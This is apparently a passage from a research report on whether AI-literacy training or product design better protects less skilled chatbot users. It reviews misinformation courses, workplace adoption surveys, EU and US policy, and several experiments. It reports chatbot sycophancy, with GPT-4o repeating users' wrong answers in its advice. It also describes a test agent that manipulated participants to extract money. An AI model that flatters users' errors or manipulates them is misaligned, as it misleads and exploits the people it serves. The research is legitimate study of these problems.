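Badrinathan later worked with Amar, other colleagues and a state government agency on a far larger programme in the state of Bihar. *Countering Misinformation Early* describes their experiment, which tested a four-month classroom course about health misinformation and included 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students offered the course became significantly better at distinguishing true information from false and relied more on science when thinking about health. PoliSciData's *Countering Misinformation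 Early* reports that the effects were still present four months later and extended to political misinformation, which the course had not covered. The students' parents also became better at recognising false information.

The extension to politics is particularly encouraging given the results with laptops in Peru, where skill on one machine hardly carried over to another. It suggests the students learned a general way of checking claims. Regular lessons at school also reach children whose families would never look for such a course. This could narrow the gap between village children and better-off children elsewhere, provided the better-off don't get similar lessons. Within the villages, the best students could still have gained more than the others, which an average would not show.

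The longer course may explain the better result in Bihar, but so may other differences. The participants were schoolchildren, the subject was health, and the lessons came with the authority of a school. The broader evidence is mixed. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) reviewed nine randomised trials in poorer parts of the world and found that the programmes worked in some cases but not all. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that a popular online game about misinformation helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

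Researchers have studied courses outside schools much less. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement by the American Psychological Association, describes a review of community programmes for health literacy that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles. It also warns that researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, which would make teaching look more effective than it is.

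### Time, support and who enrolled

The table compares the main programmes. Their results are not on a common scale, so it shows only the broad pattern.

| Programme | Teaching or support | Who took part | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computers in California | None | Pupils without a computer | None detected |
| Laptops in rural Peru | Some training for teachers | Pupils in poor districts | Clear on the XO, little or none elsewhere |
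| PRISM | Training and a year of support | Older novices, mostly on low incomes | Large after six months |
| MediaWise for Seniors | One hour online | Volunteers who were already more accurate | Large immediately afterwards |
| Video in Pakistan | General advice | Adults with low digital literacy | None detected |
| Video with feedback in Pakistan | Advice on each person's own responses | Adults with low digital literacy | Small |
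| Classroom course in Bihar | Four months of lessons | Village schoolchildren | Still present after four months |

More time did not always produce more skill. Peruvian pupils had their laptops for years and learned little about other computers, while the MediaWise volunteers improved within an hour, partly because MediaWise taught the skill that the researchers measured. Schools in Peru mostly supplied the equipment and left children to learn on their own.

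Comparing programmes in different countries can only suggest what matters, because the people and the tests also differ. The Pakistan trial and the PRISM 2.0 trial are more informative because each compared similar people whose programmes differed in one component. Adding personal feedback seemed to help in Pakistan, while adding special software in PRISM 2.0 made no clear difference once everyone had the same support. Both results support spending on help rather than on more elaborate products, but neither trial varied the amount of help from a person.

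Programmes with large effects also tended to recruit people who wanted to learn. PRISM limited this problem by excluding experienced users. MediaWise did not, so its large average effect is weak evidence of what an hour of online instruction would do for someone with no interest in it. A compulsory school course also reaches reluctant learners, but no comparable institution can require older adults to attend.

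### What carries over to AI

The gender gap in internet use closed as more people went online, and the similar gap in chatbot use has already almost closed in the United States. Income and education gaps are less likely to close as quickly, judging by how long poorer families went without computers. Watanabe's comparison of AI with the early internet gives some reason for optimism about access to AI, but not about skill in using it.

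Older people needed patient teaching to overcome their lack of experience with computers. Some of that teaching is now less necessary, because a person can talk to a chatbot without knowing about folders or menus. But PRISM mainly taught people to operate a system, where they could see immediately whether something had worked, such as sending an email. A chatbot's mistakes are much less obvious, so people may use it for months without discovering what they are doing badly.

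AI also changes faster than the devices in these trials. Someone who learned to use a mouse in 2010 could still use one ten years later, but a lesson about a particular chatbot's mistakes may be out of date within months. The results from Peru are a reason to avoid teaching skills specific to one product. Lateral reading should stay useful longer, because it does not depend on how the answer was produced. It is harder to apply to AI, though, because a fact-checking site may cover a viral headline, but nobody has fact-checked a chatbot's advice about one person's tax return.

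Regular contact may matter more for AI than it did for tablets, because chatbots can change noticeably within months. The PRISM 2.0 calls continued for seven months. Unlike a one-hour course, repeated calls let a helper correct advice that no longer applies. Ongoing support is also more expensive.

Lessons that increase suspicion could do less damage with AI than with news, because wrong answers are more common than false news. Suppose a lesson makes people reject 10 more of every 100 false items, but also 5 more of every 100 true ones. Moore and Hancock cite an estimate that about 99% of the news people see is not false. Out of 1,000 news stories, people would then reject one more false story and about 50 more true ones. If a chatbot were wrong 20% of the time, people would reject 20 more wrong answers and 40 more right ones out of 1,000. That could be worthwhile where a wrong answer is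 dangerous.

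## Whether training or product design protects less skilled users

A lesson about AI can change what people know, how they use a chatbot, whether they notice its errors, and what outcome they get, but improving one of these does not guarantee improving the next. A litigant could learn that chatbots invent cases and start looking some of them up, but still miss the invented one and lose. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, note that evaluations of AI literacy lessons usually measure only what people know, and do so by asking them to rate their own literacy.

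The classroom trial in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* measured how middle-school students used a chatbot on science problems after a short workshop. Compared with a control group, they accepted fewer prompts that were too vague to get a sufficient answer, and they asked more follow-up questions. But they were not clearly better overall at telling vague prompts from well-specified ones. Some may just have become more reluctant to accept prompts of either kind.

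### Mistakes that come back as advice

Chatbots tend to echo what their users already think, which researchers call sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested how this affects people who start out wrong. They recruited 60 people with little chatbot experience and an average age of 50, and gave them four imaginary survival situations. For each, participants ranked a set of items, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. The researchers scored rankings from 0 to 1 by how well the top six items matched the experts' choice.

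The first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items the experts had not chosen. Each additional wrong item was associated with 0.26 more wrong items in the chatbot's advice. Someone who began with four wrong items could therefore expect about 0.8 more in the advice than someone who began with one.

Advice that repeated a user's mistakes also went with worse results. For the same overall overlap between the user's list and the chatbot's, advice that repeated all of a user's wrong items scored 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, and the user's final ranking scored 0.09 lower. The second drop is probably smaller because people did not accept everything the chatbot suggested. The share of wrong answers (e in the formula for expected loss) can thus be higher for people who know less, even if they write well and use the same product as everyone else.

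Some of this may not be sycophancy, since an item can look useful to both an amateur and a language model. The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4o gave advice without talking to the user first, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. Then 28 people watched a second video with general tips on writing clear prompts, while the other 32 watched a lesson on sycophancy that advised them to keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

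| Outcome | Effect of the sycophancy lesson, compared with general tips |
|---|---|
| Chatbot repeated a wrong item at the same rank | Odds 74% lower (plausible range 27% to 91%) |
| Chatbot repeated a wrong item at any rank | No clear change |
| Accuracy of the user's final ranking | No clear change |

After the lesson, the chatbot still recommended the user's wrong items but was less likely to put them exactly where the user had. Koyuturk and colleagues call this an improvement in the advice, which overstates the result, since they report that the chatbot copied the user less, not that its advice scored higher.

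The trial is too small to show that such lessons fail. Its estimate for wrong items repeated at any rank is compatible with anything from half the odds to more than double. Both groups had also seen the first video, so the trial compared two lessons rather than a lesson with no lesson. The results do suggest a limit on what good prompting can achieve, since a user can ask for criticism but can't leave out a false assumption without knowing it is false.

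### A lesson that made people harder to persuade

Fan and colleagues had people spend about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. Participants predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. The final analysis covered 274 American adults.

People who took the lesson rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Everyone then talked to an AI agent that tried to influence them. Depending on the scenario, the agent asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to get money from them by any means, for no particular cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

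Across the three scenarios, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the lesson. In the control group, 32.4% of those who met the money-extracting agent agreed to pay. If the average effect applied to that scenario, the lesson would cut this share to about 22%, a very good result for 15 minutes of teaching. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

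The resistance extended to good causes, a drawback much like under-reliance. The amounts promised showed some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson promised the charity more ($72 on average, against $63) and the malicious agent less ($43 against $61). But few people in each scenario agreed to pay, and they all knew the payments were simulated.

The rise in self-rated literacy did not explain the resistance to persuasion, because people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI did not explain it either, because trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. The lesson may have worked because it covered persuasion as well as AI. It included examples of manipulation and had participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight, so they may have learned to recognise persuasion from any source.

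The course raised literacy scores and protected people, but the two effects were apparently unrelated, which is a problem for judging AI courses by literacy scores. Fan and colleagues tested people immediately after the lesson, so it is unknown whether the protection would last until they encountered a real scam.

### Whether weaker learners gain more

Training narrows a gap only if it helps less skilled people most, but few trials report results by initial skill, sex, age or education. *Impact of generative AI on university students' digital competences* (2026), a study of a microeconomics course at the Catholic University of Murcia in Spain, is an exception. It reports that students who learned to use chatbots strategically improved their digital skills, and that those with the lowest initial skills improved most. It concludes that such teaching can reduce gaps.

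The evidence for that is weaker than a randomised trial would usually provide. Students rated their own skills, and those who began near the top of the scale had little room to rise. The trained students also received step-by-step hints on their tests all term, while the others learned only whether they were right. The researchers randomised classes rather than individual students, and there were only five, three face-to-face and two online. With one online class in each group, there were only six ways to divide them, so a strict test that treats classes as the units could not give a p-value below one in six.

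A small study of older adults, *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), found a similar pattern. After a lesson on generative AI, participants' average scores rose by 0.72 points for knowledge, 0.47 for ethics and 0.37 for detecting AI-generated content. Detection, the skill most closely related to protection, improved least. Participants who started lowest tended to gain most, but there was no control group, so they might have improved without the lesson.

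Among chatbot users in the Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues, untrained men and women rated their literacy about equally. Trained users rated theirs higher, but the increase was only about three-fifths as large for women as for men. If training caused the increase, it created a gap between men and women, at least in confidence.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) matched people who answered a survey in 2023 with similar people who answered in 2024. Those who said they understood generative AI better were more likely to have started using it. The link was stronger for men, and there was no clear link among young women. Both surveys were observational and relied on self-ratings.

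### Encouragement at work

Employers can affect who uses AI without teaching anyone much about it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as teaching, accounting and office work. The table shows use by workers with similar characteristics in the same occupation.

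| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided its own chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily chatbot use was 7% where the employer did nothing, 18% where it only encouraged use, and 28% where it also provided software and training. Encouragement costs almost nothing, yet it was associated with a larger difference in daily use than either software or training.

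Humlum and Vestergaard call these estimates descriptive because employers' policies were not randomly assigned. They found that a firm's age, size, productivity and other recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. The results also held when they used colleagues' accounts of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own. Still, a firm whose staff already like chatbots may be more likely to encourage their use.

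Encouragement also seems to narrow gaps in use. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used a chatbot where employers did not encourage it, and 5 points less likely where they did. The age gap was about 40% smaller with encouragement. Some narrowing is inevitable when overall use rises from 47% to 83%, because men have little room left to increase. If the workforce were half women, men's odds of use would be about 1.6 times women's without encouragement and 1.4 times with it, so the gap narrows less in odds than in percentage points. Encouragement alone may have widened the gap in frequent use, while training narrowed the gap at every level of use.

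Information alone seems to have less effect. In an experiment reported in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) told Danish workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their jobs. This changed the workers' beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it. Many said that employers' restrictions or a need for training held them back, and information about ChatGPT doesn't remove those obstacles.

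More use does not necessarily mean better results. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the later survey to official records and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found that workers who received training without encouragement reported smaller benefits, perhaps because such courses aim to prevent misuse. A worker who has learned to check everything saves less time. The survey did not count errors, so it is unknown whether the checking caught enough of them to be worth the time.

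### Who takes the courses

The trials provide little evidence about who would choose to take a course. Fan's and Koyuturk's participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and the Spanish students had enrolled in microeconomics. The best clue comes from an earlier online course in judging news. The older Americans who chose to take it were already better at judging news than those who did not.

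A course that suits beginners can easily fail to narrow the gap if fewer of them enrol. At the enrolment rates in the earlier example (60% of skilled people and 20% of unskilled), each unskilled participant would have to gain three times as much as a skilled one to keep the gap between the groups from growing. No AI course has shown a difference that large on an objective test. Employers can reduce this problem by making training part of the job, but that leaves out people who have no employer.

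### Warnings, sources and questions

Product changes reach people who would never take a course. The most common change is a line saying that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council (a non-profit that makes public service advertisements), asked their American respondents to highlight the words they liked or disliked in sample messages. About three people liked "AI can make mistakes" for every two who disliked it. For "Verify the results", the ratio was four to one.

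They recommend fewer vague warnings and more instructions to check, and several respondents wanted to know how they were supposed to check. This is sensible, but it is based on what people liked, not on whether they caught more errors, and people can dislike a message for the same reason it is useful. Google also has a commercial interest in friendlier wording. They make an exception for people who are new to AI, who may need reminders more often. If a company removed warnings because regular users found them tiresome, newcomers would lose them too.

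*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows that citing sources can backfire as a safeguard, even with experts, although it gives the reader something to check. Doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer.

| Situation | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
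|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and the AI right: doctor switched | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and the AI wrong: doctor held firm | 92% | 35% |

With a supporting source, under-reliance in these disagreements fell from 66% to 23%, but over-reliance rose from 8% to 65%. If the sources caused both changes, they would improve the final answers only when the AI was right in more than 57% of the disagreements in which either it or the doctor was right. A strong model would probably be right that often, which fits the finding that the doctors became more accurate overall. But doctors would be much less likely to reject the errors it still made.

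The sources may not fully explain the result, because doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that a source supported it. It is also unclear how far the result applies to patients, who would be less able to tell whether a cited medical paper supports the claim.

A more selective safeguard would challenge only the people who need it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests an assistant that argues for a different answer when the user's trust is high and gives reasons for its own answer when trust is low. In principle, this causes less under-reliance than warning everybody. But a person who rightly trusts a correct answer also gets the counter-argument, and may be talked out of it.

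Developers can also change how the model writes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that part of a chatbot's confident tone comes from training, because the people who rate its answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are right. The paper suggests rewarding models for admitting uncertainty and adding small obstacles, such as an extra click, before important decisions. It gives reasons for these proposals but does not measure their effects. An extra click also slows every user slightly, including the many times when the answer is right.

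There is better evidence for having the AI ask users questions, which made diagnoses more accurate in Google's symptom study. This approach does not require users to be suspicious of the AI, so it should cause little under-reliance, though it takes more of their time.

Defaults matter most in free versions, because people who know little about AI are unlikely to change a setting or pay for a better model. The closest thing to a test of a protective default is Cahyono's remedy, in which the model lists the essential points before it sees any notes about the user. This reduced critical omissions without any effort from the user, but many remained.

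### Who should carry the burden

Supporters of AI literacy argue that it gives people control over any product they use. Fan and colleagues criticize detectors and labels for treating people as passive recipients, and cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not reliably reduce its influence. Critics reply that teaching people to cope with a faulty product leaves the fault in place and puts the heaviest burden on those with the least time and knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view, supporting user education but expecting diminishing returns from it as long as products encourage over-reliance.

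In the earlier example, A checks AI answers well, while B seldom checks them and loses more per mistake. The table shows how three invented improvements would affect the inequality between them.

| Improvement | A's yearly loss | B's yearly loss | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $432 | $332 | 4.3 |
| The product makes a quarter fewer errors for both | $75 | $324 | $249 | 4.3 |
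| B takes a course and catches 60% of errors instead of 40% | $100 | $288 | $188 | 2.9 |
| A takes a course and catches 90% instead of 80% | $50 | $432 | $382 | 8.6 |

A better product helps B most in dollars, but B still loses 4.3 times as much as A. Training can reduce inequality more than a better product does if it reaches B, but it can increase inequality substantially if it reaches only A.

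The ranking experiment mostly supports the critics. Its participants had heard about sycophancy, and half had learned specific ways to counter it, yet the advice they received still repeated their mistakes. Only the developer can make a model less likely to do this. The supporters' best evidence is the role-playing lesson, which worked against three quite different kinds of persuasion. The lesson is also relevant to a danger that product rules handle badly, because a criminal who builds an AI agent to extract money will not add a warning or a helpful question.

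Responsibility should therefore depend on the harm. Developers should have the main responsibility for wrong answers from mainstream chatbots, since they can lower the error rate even for people who will never take a course. This argument relies more on the number of people developers can reach than on proven results. Most tests of product changes have measured the answers or what people say they like, and the one that examined doctors' decisions found a serious side effect. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the known cases of harm from inaccurate chatbot answers are often isolated, which they attribute partly to poor measurement. For scams, the case is stronger for teaching people and having banks stop suspicious payments.

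### What the law requires and whom it reaches

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed a legal duty on AI literacy since 2 February 2025. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. As Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) explains, these organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them.

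The duty is now weaker. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop it and have the Commission and national governments encourage literacy instead. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty, but in a softer form. Under the amended article, in force since 27 July 2026, organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

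According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an organisation may choose any format and content for its training and needs neither a certificate nor an AI officer. An employer could therefore comply with a course that nobody has tested for its effect on errors. The regulator recommends keeping records, because a lack of literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm.

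Article 4 reaches people mainly through their work. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer. A pensioner who asks a chatbot about a rash is therefore not a deployer, and the company behind the chatbot must train its staff but not its customers. In the Dutch childcare benefit affair, such a law would have required training for the officials who reviewed flagged applications, but not for the parents.

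US federal policy relies on promoting AI education and training. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI education that set up a White House task force, directed the Education Department to prioritise AI in certain teacher-training grants, and called for more apprenticeships in AI-related work. In August 2025 the Labor Department encouraged states to spend existing job-training money on AI literacy. These measures can reach pupils whose schools take part and adults who enter a training programme, but they offer little to older people who have left work, the group that understands and uses AI least.

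Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) that the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had instead announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

A school ban on chatbots protects pupils from wrong answers and from having a chatbot do their work, but only where the school can enforce it. A child with a phone can use the same chatbot at home. The ban could then widen inequality if better-off parents teach their children to question AI and other parents cannot, because it removes the one place where all pupils might have had the same lesson. A school could avoid this by teaching how chatbots go wrong without letting pupils use one, for instance by having the class find mistakes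 in printed answers.
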